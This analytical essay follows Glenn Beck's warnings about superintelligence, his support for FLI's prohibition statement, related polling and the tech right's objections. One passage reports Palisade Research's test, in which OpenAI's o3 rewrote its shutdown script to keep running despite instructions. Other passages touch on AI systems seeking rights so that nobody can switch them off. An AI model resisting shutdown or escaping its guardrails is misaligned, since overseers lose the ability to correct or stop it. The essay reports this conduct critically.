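On 15 January 2018 Beck told his co-host, Stu Burguiere, that three pages would be enough to make anyone want to read *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about AI escaping human control. "It may mean the end of humans," he said, according to an account on his website that a radio station reposted as *Our Final Invention warns that artificial intelligence could end human life* (2018). The next day he interviewed William Hertling, who writes novels about the singularity. They discussed whether people would be able to "opt out" of AI, according to TheBlaze's *Listen* (2018). Beck founded TheBlaze, so its write-ups are good evidence of what he said but not of whether he was right.

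Beck was already discussing the subject nearly five years before ChatGPT's release, so he was not following a fashion. By April 2023, when the subject had become fashionable, he was warning that a system told to "protect the planet" might conclude that it should kill all humans. AI researchers have long had the same worry, that a machine will follow its instructions literally rather than do what their author meant. But TheBlaze's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (2023) reports that Beck ruled out regulation, on the grounds that it would only lead to more government power. He advised people to stop worshipping technology, rely more on each other and practise self-control, which was a very small remedy for the danger he had described.

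Beck was still fatalistic in the first half of 2025. His column *Glenn: Stargate's dark truth* was about Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres and power plants. "You can't stop it," he wrote. He called AI "the ultimate jailer", by which he meant surveillance by governments and corporations more than runaway machines. He agreed with Trump that America should lead, writing, "If anyone must master AGI, it better be us." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

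Around the end of May, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, Beck read out a newspaper report on an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety firm. Palisade gave AI models a series of maths problems and inserted a shutdown instruction after the third. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the shutdown script and kept running. TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck warns of AI's 'quiet detonation'* (2025) adds that o3 did this even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Beck drew a religious lesson from the experiment, saying that people had decided that God doesn't exist and "our creation may do the same to us".

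The experiment supports a less dramatic explanation, that a model rewarded in training for finishing problems may remove whatever stops it from finishing, without any idea of rebellion or survival. That isn't very reassuring, because the off switch fails either way.

Some of Beck's other evidence was poor. He asked Grok 3, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, about its own guardrails. According to TheBlaze, it answered that they would be like "a toddler's playpen" if it were far more powerful. But chatbots tend to follow the questioner's lead, and Beck was asking about doom. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he told listeners that it scored "100% on any test for any field". TheBlaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) repeats this claim, but a few lines later gives the model's score on ARC-AGI, a test of progress toward general intelligence, as 16.2 percent.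 Beck concluded that this was the last year "before things get really weird". A copy of the article is now among the House of Representatives' hearing documents.

### A tool or a master

In the Grok 4 segment, Beck described three stages of AI. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, and he placed the technology of July 2025 at this stage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any intellectual task that a person can, usually better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses people at everything and makes them obsolete. He thinks that once "you hit AGI, the road to ASI could be overnight" because of recursive self-improvement, in which a system rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting code, and repeats the process faster than people can follow.

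Beck puts the stages in the usual order but is careless about the boundaries between them. In December 2025 he said that an AGI could do everything a human can do "and it's the best at it". Such a machine would already meet the definition of superintelligence in FLI's preamble, so the statement's ban would begin somewhere within Beck's second stage, AGI. That became awkward in June 2026, when Marc Andreessen declared that AGI had arrived. In TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026), Beck takes the claim seriously and worries that people will stop thinking for themselves, but he also tells them to use AI as a personal "staff". He said a single mother could get free tutoring and legal explanations, and that the upside was "staggering". He surely did not mean the superintelligence he had asked the world to ban.

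Beck cares about who gives the orders. On the day of the launch, he said that people need not be afraid of AI as long as they treat it as a tool and remember that "you are the master". He thought many people would give up that control by letting their minds weaken and leaving their decisions to a program that would have obeyed them. Self-discipline, the remedy he offered in 2023, could prevent this. But he also said that if AI becomes general intelligence or superintelligence, "you're a slave to it", and self-discipline doesn't help against a master that is cleverer in every way. He therefore needed a different remedy for superintelligence, and FLI proposed one. The preamble also distinguishes useful AI tools from superintelligence, so Beck could sign without opposing any AI that he liked.

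AI companies now sell products that fit neither word. An agent is a program that carries out a whole task for its user, such as planning a trip, sending emails or paying bills. People want agents because, unlike a hammer, they make decisions. Beck's Stargate column predicted that agents would bring convenience, but also dependence and surveillance. He has not said how many decisions a tool can take over before it stops being a tool, and a law based on his distinction would have to specify that.

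### The interview with Tegmark

Tegmark came on Beck's show on 22 October 2025, a couple of hours after the statement came out, by Beck's account. Beck read it out, listed some of the signers, called the presence of the historian Yuval Noah Harari "mind-boggling", and asked, "What is it that we all have in common here?" In the rush transcript, published as *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Tegmark replies that "they aren't human", which is presumably a mishearing of the opposite. He compared the signers to people facing an invasion from space, who wouldn't care how the person next to them had voted if a strange ship started shooting.

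Beck urged his listeners to sign the statement and pass it on, though he told them he disagreed with some of the signers about almost everything. "This is the end of humanity, if we lose control of our technology," he said. Tegmark, a physicist, was less certain, telling listeners that a superintelligence beyond human control "wipes out humanity, maybe". Neither man explained how losing control would lead to extinction, and Beck also spoke of a different outcome, slavery.

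Beck's name was already on the list, so nothing Tegmark said that day can have persuaded him to sign. But Beck kept asking how anyone could stop superintelligence. A few months earlier, he had written "You can't stop it" about Stargate. Tegmark replied that lobbyists want people to think superintelligence is unstoppable, and that fewer than one in twenty Americans wanted the race. He argued that China's rulers would not want to lose control either. He also cited two precedents and an old essay by Sam Altman.

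#### Human cloning

Tegmark cited human cloning as a technology that people gave up even though it would have been profitable. He said he could make a lot of money by cloning Beck and other talented people, altering their DNA and selling their services. But people discussed cloning in the 1970s, decided that they might lose control of their own species, and stigmatised it so thoroughly that it didn't happen. When Beck recalled that somebody in China had done it, Tegmark agreed and said the Chinese government had jailed the man.

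They were almost certainly thinking of He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. He had not cloned anyone. China did imprison him, so the point about China still holds, but the corrected history is less comforting because one determined scientist broke a strong taboo against altering human embryos. The two edited children are no danger to anybody, but if a single laboratory broke a taboo on superintelligence, punishing it afterwards might be impossible.

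The financial incentives for cloning and AI are also less comparable than Tegmark made them sound. A clone of Beck would take decades to grow up, would have the same rights as anyone else, and might not want to work in radio. AI companies already earn billions from each step toward more capable systems. Still, Tegmark was answering the claim that whatever is possible and profitable will get built, and cloning does refute that claim.

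#### Thalidomide and drug approval

Tegmark's other precedent was medicine. He said companies could once sell any drug they liked in a supermarket, until a tragedy made people angry enough to demand safety standards. He was talking about thalidomide (transcribed as "a town called Solidify"), a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In the transcript, he says it caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. TheBlaze's article on the interview also gives the figure of over 100,000, but does not say the births were in America.

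Both versions are badly wrong. Vargesson's medical review *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (2015) reports that over 10,000 children were born with severe defects across the 46 countries where companies sold the drug. The true total can't be known because many affected pregnancies ended in miscarriage. The United States was not one of those countries, and *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history by the public broadcaster WETA, reports 17 cases there. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* attributes even these to investigational samples that doctors had handed out and to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. The figure on air was about ten times too high for the world and nearly six thousand times too high for America. The transcript is unreliable enough that "American" might not be Tegmark's word, but he was clearly explaining how America came to regulate its drugs.

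America escaped because it already had the kind of rule that Tegmark was recommending. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, manufacturers had to provide evidence of a drug's safety before they could sell it. Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, received the thalidomide application in 1960 and refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects. The narrow escape helped to pass the 1962 Drug Amendments, a pending bill that strengthened the rules.

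The true story suits the statement better than Tegmark's version, in which the rules come after a catastrophe. That would be too late for a technology that might kill everyone. Kelsey could reject thalidomide without proving that it was dangerous, because the company had to prove that it was safe and couldn't. FLI's statement would put the same burden on anyone who wants to build a superintelligence.

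The comparison still has weak points. The law kept thalidomide off the market but let the company make the drug and distribute samples for research, whereas the statement would prohibit development itself. It has to if the danger begins when the machine is first switched on rather than when it is sold. Harm to children in other countries also proved Kelsey right, but there would be no other country to learn from with a superintelligence. Safety tests can also mislead. Vargesson notes that mice, the usual laboratory animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or primates, so a company could have tested the drug in good faith and seen little harm. An AI laboratory that relied on the wrong test could make the same mistake.

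It's an odd precedent for Beck's programme, because the heroine is a federal official who held up a private company's product for more than a year. Beck said "Right" when Tegmark remarked that no scientist he knew wanted to abolish the FDA.

#### Altman's "The Merge"

Tegmark also read from an essay that he said Altman wrote before his media team told him to tone down the rhetoric. The Nation (2026) dates it to 2017. The quotation is close to the original, though the transcript garbles it. Altman, in *The Merge*, writes that people will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". They can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to something bigger.)

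Tegmark told Beck that Altman was arguing for people to merge with machines. That's a fair description, since Altman's essay calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Altman reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI would be better off on one team. Tegmark, talking about his two-year-old son, suggested that people would be forced to merge, but the essay doesn't propose that. It also doesn't mention creating God, which was how Beck described Altman's ambition. Altman defines merging very loosely, to include anything from electrodes in the brain to a future in which "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thinks it has already started, because phones direct what people do and algorithms decide what they feel. Beck made a similar complaint in 2023, when he said that people scrolling with bowed heads looked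 as if they were praying.

The essay is therefore mixed evidence of intent. Altman was publicly resigning himself to something he thought "probably" could not be stopped more than he was announcing a plan. That may be worse, since his work at OpenAI was helping to bring it about. He also asked for worldwide coordination, which Tegmark left out, although it would have helped his case. By 2026 Altman was saying that he wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Tegmark would presumably attribute this change to public relations.

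Altman had already addressed Tegmark's cloning argument in his essay, where he writes that scientific advances eventually happen "if the laws of physics do not prevent it". Cloning is a counterexample so far, but it is hard to disprove a claim that something will eventually happen.

### Glenn AI and George

On 27 October, five days after he signed, Beck announced an AI product of his own. Deseret News (2025) describes it as an online library called The Torch, with a chatbot named George trained on the works of the founding fathers. In *My new AI project will change EVERYTHING about education*, Beck says George runs on an isolated server and answers "without hallucination", meaning it doesn't invent things. He had also digitised thirty years of his own books and broadcasts, which became Glenn AI. In December he was promoting its first offering, a Christmas song.

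The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington* describes George as part of a broader effort to build right-wing alternatives to supposedly biased AI, and argues that the pattern should worry everyone. Beck was not being hypocritical when he signed the statement and also made George. A chatbot confined to old documents is one of the clearest examples of AI as a tool, and he had said months earlier that AI in the right hands would be fine.

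Beck's claims for George are harder to accept, because it has invented quotations, which is what people usually mean by hallucination. In February 2026 he asked it what the founders would do about an invention that might put half of Americans out of work but might also be the greatest ever made. In The Glenn Beck Program's *MAGA Goes Off on Pam Bondi's Hearing. Glenn Has Some Thoughts* (2026), he read out speeches for Washington, Jefferson, Franklin and others that none of them ever gave. He first said that George had used actual lines from the founders, then admitted he had no idea whether Franklin would have said any such thing.

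The discussion is more useful as a guide to Beck's own views. When his producer asked which founder he agreed with, he chose the artificial Franklin, who would put a newly discovered fire to work but never leave it "ungoverned". None of George's founders wanted to forbid the invention. Four months after signing a call for prohibition, Beck was content with limits. However, he had asked about a machine that takes people's jobs, which he has never proposed to ban, and not about one that takes control.

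### The personhood amendment

In late December 2025, Beck made his most original proposal, a constitutional amendment called the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood". TheBlaze's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) prints his draft, which would bar American law from recognising any AI as a person, however capable. No AI could have civil rights or constitutional protections, or sue or be sued. Congress and the states could both enforce the ban, and people could still use AI in business, science, education and defence.

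Beck signed because he worries that people will lose the ability to shut AI down. He expects AI companies, and AI systems themselves, to campaign for machines' civil rights, because "if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down". On this view, AI could also vote, and people might lose control of it without any technical failure if a court ordered them not to shut it down. No other right-wing signatory on FLI's list had described the danger in quite this way.

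The amendment would do little against the superintelligence that Beck describes elsewhere, because a machine that can outwit everyone could keep running without a court's permission. The draft also expressly preserves the legal personhood of corporations, so an AI that ran a company could still own property and go to court in the company's name. And it doesn't deal with people who have computer chips in their brains. Beck asks, "Are you now AI, or are you a person?" but doesn't answer.

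Even so, the draft shows what sort of law he is comfortable with. It creates no agency and gives no official any discretion. It sets a limit in the Constitution and lets the states help enforce it, which is the opposite of the preemption that Republicans had fought over that summer. However, its enforcement clause is nearly word for word that of the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol in 1919 and which conservatives don't usually cite as an example of limited government.

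### Why a critic of government backed a ban

Beck still distrusts the federal government. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, with voting shares and seats on their boards. "Not on your life," Beck said in TheBlaze's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan*. He thought the plan would give the government "unimaginable power". Tegmark had held up drug regulation to him as a model, but Beck cited the government's dealings with Pfizer over Covid vaccines as a warning.

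His positions fit together if he objects to anybody holding that power. Sanders's plan would give the government a share in a superintelligence, and a licensing agency would give it a say over who else may have one. A ban, at least on paper, would leave it unbuilt, so neither Altman nor a senator could use it. Someone who distrusts both big companies and big government can therefore prefer a ban to regulation, even though a ban sounds more drastic.

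Beck probably also thinks of superintelligence as an invader. He has called Grok 4 "an alien life form" and used the same comparison for superintelligence. Most believers in limited government accept that the state should defend the country. Tegmark's spaceship comparison therefore suited Beck, because it presented superintelligence as a question of defence rather than of business regulation, which he instinctively opposes.

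Enforcing the prohibition would still require someone to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what they are running on them, and only a government could do that. During the interview, Beck asked whether it was even possible to catch people with laboratories and computing time before they started. Tegmark said it certainly was and moved on to biotechnology, and Beck did not press him. In May 2026 Beck told Allie Beth Stuckey, another Blaze host, about a senior source in the technology world who expected governments to step in and say "Stop, not allowed". The source thought countries such as Russia and China might start killing developers who refused, and Stuckey asked whether that was the only way.

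In that conversation, reported in TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck* (2026), Beck also said of superintelligence that "you're never going to be able to control it" and that any safeguard would be "a baby gate". If he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus that FLI's statement requires before the ban is lifted, so the ban would be permanent. The government he distrusts would have to monitor the country's computers for as long as anyone knew how to build superintelligence.

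## Did conservative audiences agree with them?

Bannon and Beck both promoted the statement on air the day it came out. Most Republicans already shared some of their worry about AI, though fewer wanted to stop companies from building it, and there is little evidence that either man changed Republicans' minds. Only polls directly measure whether conservative audiences agreed. Coverage in other conservative media reflects what editors thought their audiences would tolerate, and the signature count includes anyone in the world who filled in the form.

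### Coverage elsewhere on the right

Fox covered the statement on launch day, and the Future of Life Institute reposted remarks from the coverage. A speaker called "controllable" the key word in the text and warned that "this thing could fly off the handle". The institute was promoting its own petition and had reason to choose favourable remarks, so they don't show what Fox's hosts thought in general.

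Turning Point USA, the conservative student organisation that Charlie Kirk founded, published a neutral news report on its website the same week. The report lists Bannon and Beck between Susan Rice and Prince Harry, summarises the preamble and repeats FLI's polling figures without comment. A young Trump supporter who read it would have learned that two famous conservatives had signed, and would have seen no suggestion that signing was disloyal. FLI wanted roughly this effect when it talked about common knowledge, but the report doesn't show that any reader was persuaded.

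Beck founded TheBlaze, so its article about his interview with Tegmark can't count as an independent opinion. The site's parent company also featured a sceptic, Stokes.

Wynton Hall works at Breitbart, which Bannon ran before he joined Trump's 2016 campaign. Hall argues that fear of job losses serves the left, presumably because people who expect a machine to take their job are more willing to accept a bigger welfare state. Bannon has praised Hall, although Bannon himself talks about an "AI jobs apocalypse". A conservative could accept Hall's point and still sign a statement about superintelligence, but he would then have to campaign without mentioning jobs, the part of the subject that voters find easiest to picture.

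### The signature count

The list opened with about 800 public figures, and Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 names on launch day. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had more than 15,000. Turning Point reported 29,000 within days, the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 soon afterwards, and FLI had about 65,000 by the end of October. FLI's page for the statement now lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, a group that campaigns against large corporations, mostly from the left.

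More than 90% of the signatures therefore came in the first ten days or so. Only a few thousand have been added since, although AI became a much bigger political issue over the following year. The count seems to reflect publicity around the launch more than public opinion.

The signatures also don't show which party the signers support. FLI gives no breakdown by party, people outside the United States can sign, and the only large block of signatures with a known origin is Ekō's. Even if every signer had voted for Trump in 2024, they would make up less than 0.1% of his 77 million voters.

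Beck told his listeners to sign, and some presumably did, but FLI does not seem to have said how many signers came from his programme. The first 15,000 names came in on a day when Reuters, the Associated Press and dozens of other outlets carried the story. The best-documented reaction from either man's audience is still the June 2025 telephone campaign, in which callers objected to preemption.

### FLI's poll

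The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, on 19 October 2025, three days before the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance" on virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to the preamble's definition of superintelligence. They also read that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve themselves, that Meta and OpenAI intended to build them, and that many researchers thought progress from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. They read in one sentence that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They rated six benefits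 as reasons to build the technology and six risks, including human extinction, as reasons not to.

That briefing is fairly balanced, but few voters have ever spent so long on the subject. The answers show what people think after some prompting, which may differ from their usual opinions.

Thirty percent said that no one should ever build superhuman AI, and another 34 percent said that it should be built only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. FLI adds these together to get its headline figure of 64 percent. The pollsters classed a further 16 percent as "ambiguous" and 16 percent as "bought in", a group that would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

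It is fair to add the first two answers together to show that most people don't want superintelligence built now. The total is a less fair measure of support for the statement, because people who answered "never" aren't asking for a prohibition that scientists and the public can lift. They are closer to Bannon, who calls the whole enterprise a blasphemy. Only the 34 percent hold something like FLI's own position, and their answer leaves out the second of its two conditions, public consent.

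The 5 percent figure is more problematic. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5 percent of respondents wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible". FLI describes them as the supporters of the status quo, and Fortune and Turning Point repeated the description. In Hardin's press release, Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he told Beck's listeners much the same.

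Not all of the 95 percent agree with Tegmark. They include the ambiguous 16 percent, a few who gave no clear answer, and about 11 percent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. Several companies competing to build a product through those processes reasonably describes the race Tegmark wants to stop. If the 11 percent are counted as accepting the status quo, about 16 percent of adults accept it and 64 percent reject it. Tegmark could have quoted that four-to-one majority without exaggerating.

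Another result in the survey suggests that even the 5 percent figure depends on how the pollsters asked the question. When people rated several approaches separately, 39 percent of those who knew least about current AI supported unrestricted development. That group was 15 percent of the sample, so its supporters alone make up about 6 percent of all adults. Among people who work in AI, support was 52 percent.

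#### Republicans in FLI's sample

The published report gives party figures for some questions but no full party breakdown for this one, so the Republican position has to be inferred. Republicans make up 47 percent of the "bought in" group, and those Republicans are about 7.5 percent of all adults. If between a third and 45 percent of the sample was Republican, roughly a fifth of Republicans were happy for companies to go ahead. The pollsters describe the much larger group of opponents as ideologically similar to adults overall. Most Republicans therefore probably agreed with Bannon and Beck on the basic question, though enthusiasm for superhuman AI was more common among Republicans than in the rest of the country.

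Republicans preferred "heavily regulated development" to the other approaches on offer. An immediate pause did not make the top three for either Republicans or Democrats. One in five adults, and 31 percent of Republican women, trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, which would have pleased Bannon. He would have been less pleased that the public's first choice to make decisions about superhuman AI was international scientific organisations.

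### Republicans in other polls

Other pollsters have asked about AI in general more than about superintelligence, so none of their results directly tests FLI's. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September 2026. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from the same month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a September survey for The Economist. Politico groups respondents by their 2024 vote, while the other two group them by party.

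| Poll | View | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |
| Landymore | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 60% | 70% |
| Landymore | Development should pause | 44% | 58% |
| Landymore | Development should continue for its benefits | 40% | 28% |
| YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% |

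Republicans are worried, but less so than Democrats on all of these measures. Answers to Politico's questions about danger and pausing show that at least 16 percent of Trump voters think AI has a moderate or higher chance of destroying humanity and still don't support a pause. Those views are consistent if they think that China would carry on regardless, or that nobody can stop the technology. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with countries like China. It also quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who expects AI to keep advancing and says "the speed doesn't really bother me", though she worries that it will make people lazy and isolated.

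About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. Among the independent polls, this result comes closest to measuring the fear of losing control, and it is encouraging for the signers. But it was easy for respondents to agree, because the question didn't mention what the country might have to give up.

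People answer differently when a poll offers something milder than a ban. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, FLI had found 64 percent support for an "immediate pause." Public opinion probably did not soften during a year of growing alarm. More likely, the results differ because FLI's respondents judged the pause on its own, while Quinnipiac's could pick "slow down" from a list, and many people who would accept a pause prefer something less drastic.

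Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. On this question the public is closer to Bannon, who talks mostly about AI's owners, than to Beck.

All of these September surveys took place in an unusually anxious month. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that the company was gambling with people's lives, and Amodei had called for the leading companies to slow down together. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) is a better guide to the mood just after the statement. It reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans and conservatives were more likely than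 others to prefer rapid development, but most of them still preferred careful development.

#### Preemption

Pollsters have asked Republican voters about preemption more often. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports a June 2025 survey of 763 voters, in which Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found a similar gap that year, with 50 percent of Republicans against and 31 percent in favour.

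Politico's *Poll* (2026), a survey reported in May, found that 59 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, while 24 percent wanted to leave them to the states and 13 percent thought Washington should stay out and let the market decide. Opposition to preemption should therefore not be read as a passion for states' rights. Many of the people who oppose it would probably accept a federal law that replaced the state ones, as long as it contained actual rules.

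#### Who paid for the polls

Sacks has claimed that distrust of AI is paid for, and advocacy groups did commission several of these surveys. The Institute for Family Studies says in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it has publicly warned against preemption. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, 58 percent of Republicans distrust AI companies to put safety first and 18 percent trust them to. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

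The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) has the worst wording. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards. One question asked them to choose between Sacks, with the line "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with a promise to "make sure that things stay safe". Bessent won by 71 percent to 12. The wording favored him, because hardly anyone opposes things staying safe and the question had introduced the subject as oversight of "Big Tech". Another question in the survey is more useful because it offered three real policies. On that one, 71 percent chose independent testing required by law, 17 percent chose voluntary testing, and 12 percent chose no testing standards.

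Wording like this can inflate a majority, but it doesn't explain why pollsters with no stake in the matter, such as Fox News and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, find majorities too. Annenberg (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens early in the year and found that most Republicans, like most Democrats, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Did the commentators lead their audience or follow it?

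Voters were worried about AI before the statement. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) found that 83 percent of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 72 percent wanted to slow it down. Large majorities were concerned regardless of party. FLI's interviewers had finished their survey seventeen days before Bannon and Beck discussed the statement on air.

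Given these dates, the statement cannot have created the worry, but the broadcasters could have. Beck had been warning his audience since 2018, and *War Room* had been attacking transhumanism since about 2021. But Democrats were worried too, and very few of them can have got the idea from Steve Bannon. ChatGPT, films about killer robots and the AI companies' own warnings reached people in both parties.

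Republicans didn't become more worried than other voters after the statement, either. In Balara's account, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, with rises of 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats. The share also rose by 10 points among rural voters, who lean Republican, but Balara doesn't list Republicans or conservatives among the groups with notable increases. Opposition to preemption barely changed after the statement. Voters opposed it by 55 percent to 18 in June 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found a split of 57 to 19 in November, when the proposal had moved to a military spending bill.

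Voters who identify with the MAGA movement, the group Bannon was most likely to be leading if he led anyone, are less worried about AI than other Trump voters. In Politico's May poll, they split evenly, at 42 percent each, between making AI safe and beating China with fewer safeguards, while 54 percent of non-MAGA Trump voters put safety first. MAGA voters were also less likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that the strongest MAGA supporters were the group most receptive to data centres, although even they opposed having one nearby by 42 percent to 25.

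This is evidence against Bannon's influence but doesn't disprove it. People who call themselves MAGA are also the most loyal to Trump, who wants AI built quickly, and they might have been even keener on AI without *War Room*. Most of them probably don't listen to the show, so even a large change among listeners might not show up in the group's average.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a burst of coverage and record which programmes they follow. If the commentators shape their listeners' views, opposition should rise among those listeners and stay flat among otherwise similar Republicans who never tune in. If the commentators are responding to their listeners, the listeners should become worried before the airtime increases. Even then, worried people might be choosing shows that share their worry. A pollster could avoid that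 problem with an experiment, showing one random half of a Republican sample the statement with Bannon's and Beck's names on it and the other half the same text with only the scientists' names. Any difference in support would measure the immediate effect of the two names, but not whether it lasts.

The present evidence suggests that the two men mostly said what many of their listeners already partly believed. Their influence may lie in getting people to act on those beliefs. Trump voters disliked the moratorium before the Senate voted on it, but senators can ignore opinions that nobody acts on, and Bannon gave his audience a reason to call their senators that day. FLI's statement gave the two men no such opportunity. There was no bill or vote to influence, so listeners who agreed with the statement could do little more than sign it.

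## How did the tech right respond?

The statement proposed no bill for the tech right to oppose, and few people on that side answered it directly. The most careful answer came from Dean Ball, a former Trump official who takes some of the dangers of AI seriously. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more outspoken that autumn, but he was attacking an AI company and, later, a group of rich donors.

*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 17 October that Sacks had accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks meant that Anthropic frightens officials into writing rules that suit it. Albergotti thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere, and that Sacks believed the predictions of catastrophe had already turned out wrong. The accusation would not have applied to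 the statement FLI published five days later, because a prohibition would stop Anthropic along with everyone else, and Amodei did not sign.

### Ball's case against a ban

Ball had worked in the White House science office, where he helped to write America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. By the autumn he was at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Mowshowitz, who collected the first exchanges over the statement, reports that Ball called it counterproductive and silly. His argument, put together from those exchanges and from a later debate with Tegmark, runs as follows:

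1. A prohibition works only if somebody enforces it.
2. Enforcement in one country is not enough, because somebody elsewhere would build superintelligence soon after it became possible.
3. The enforcer therefore needs power over the whole world, with nobody able to check it.
4. The ban lasts until superintelligence is safe, but nobody can find out whether it is safe without building at least large parts of it.
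5. So either the research stops and the ban never ends, or the enforcer lets a chosen group do the research, and that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

Anyone who wrote this out as a policy, Ball said, would find that it "would not feel nice to sign".

Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label is a poor description, since the statement's preamble welcomes AI tools. Krishnan's objection also seems inconsistent with his own forecast. Mowshowitz points out that Krishnan does not expect even human-level AI any time soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence would do the industry no harm for years.

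The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, objected to such bans in general. According to ITIF's summary of his article, Daniel Castro argues that they rest on "speculation, not evidence" and would halt scientific progress. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also said that a ban would freeze progress. Castro's examples of progress are breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research that existing systems are helping to make, but the statement would not ban those systems. He prefers audits of high-risk systems and a body that monitors incidents. Monitoring incidents is a good way to make aircraft safer because investigators can study each crash before the next one, but it would not help much if the first serious AI incident were the loss of control that the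 signers fear.

### Does a ban need a world government?

Several people replied to Ball within days. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, defended statements that declare an aim without saying how to achieve it. He argued that such a statement shows people that others care, and that they can work out plans afterwards. He also asked why even the enforcement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

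Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said only "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until proven safe" part concerned him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised. He imagined that FLI had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to "never" as well, in different words.

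Ball's remark weakens his own argument. A permanent ban would need as much policing as a temporary one, and probably more, because it would last longer. If Ball could have tolerated "never", the global enforcer can't have been his main worry. His main objection seems to be that "until" turns a moral declaration into a procedure. Somebody would have to run the tests and announce the result, and Ball distrusts whoever that would be.

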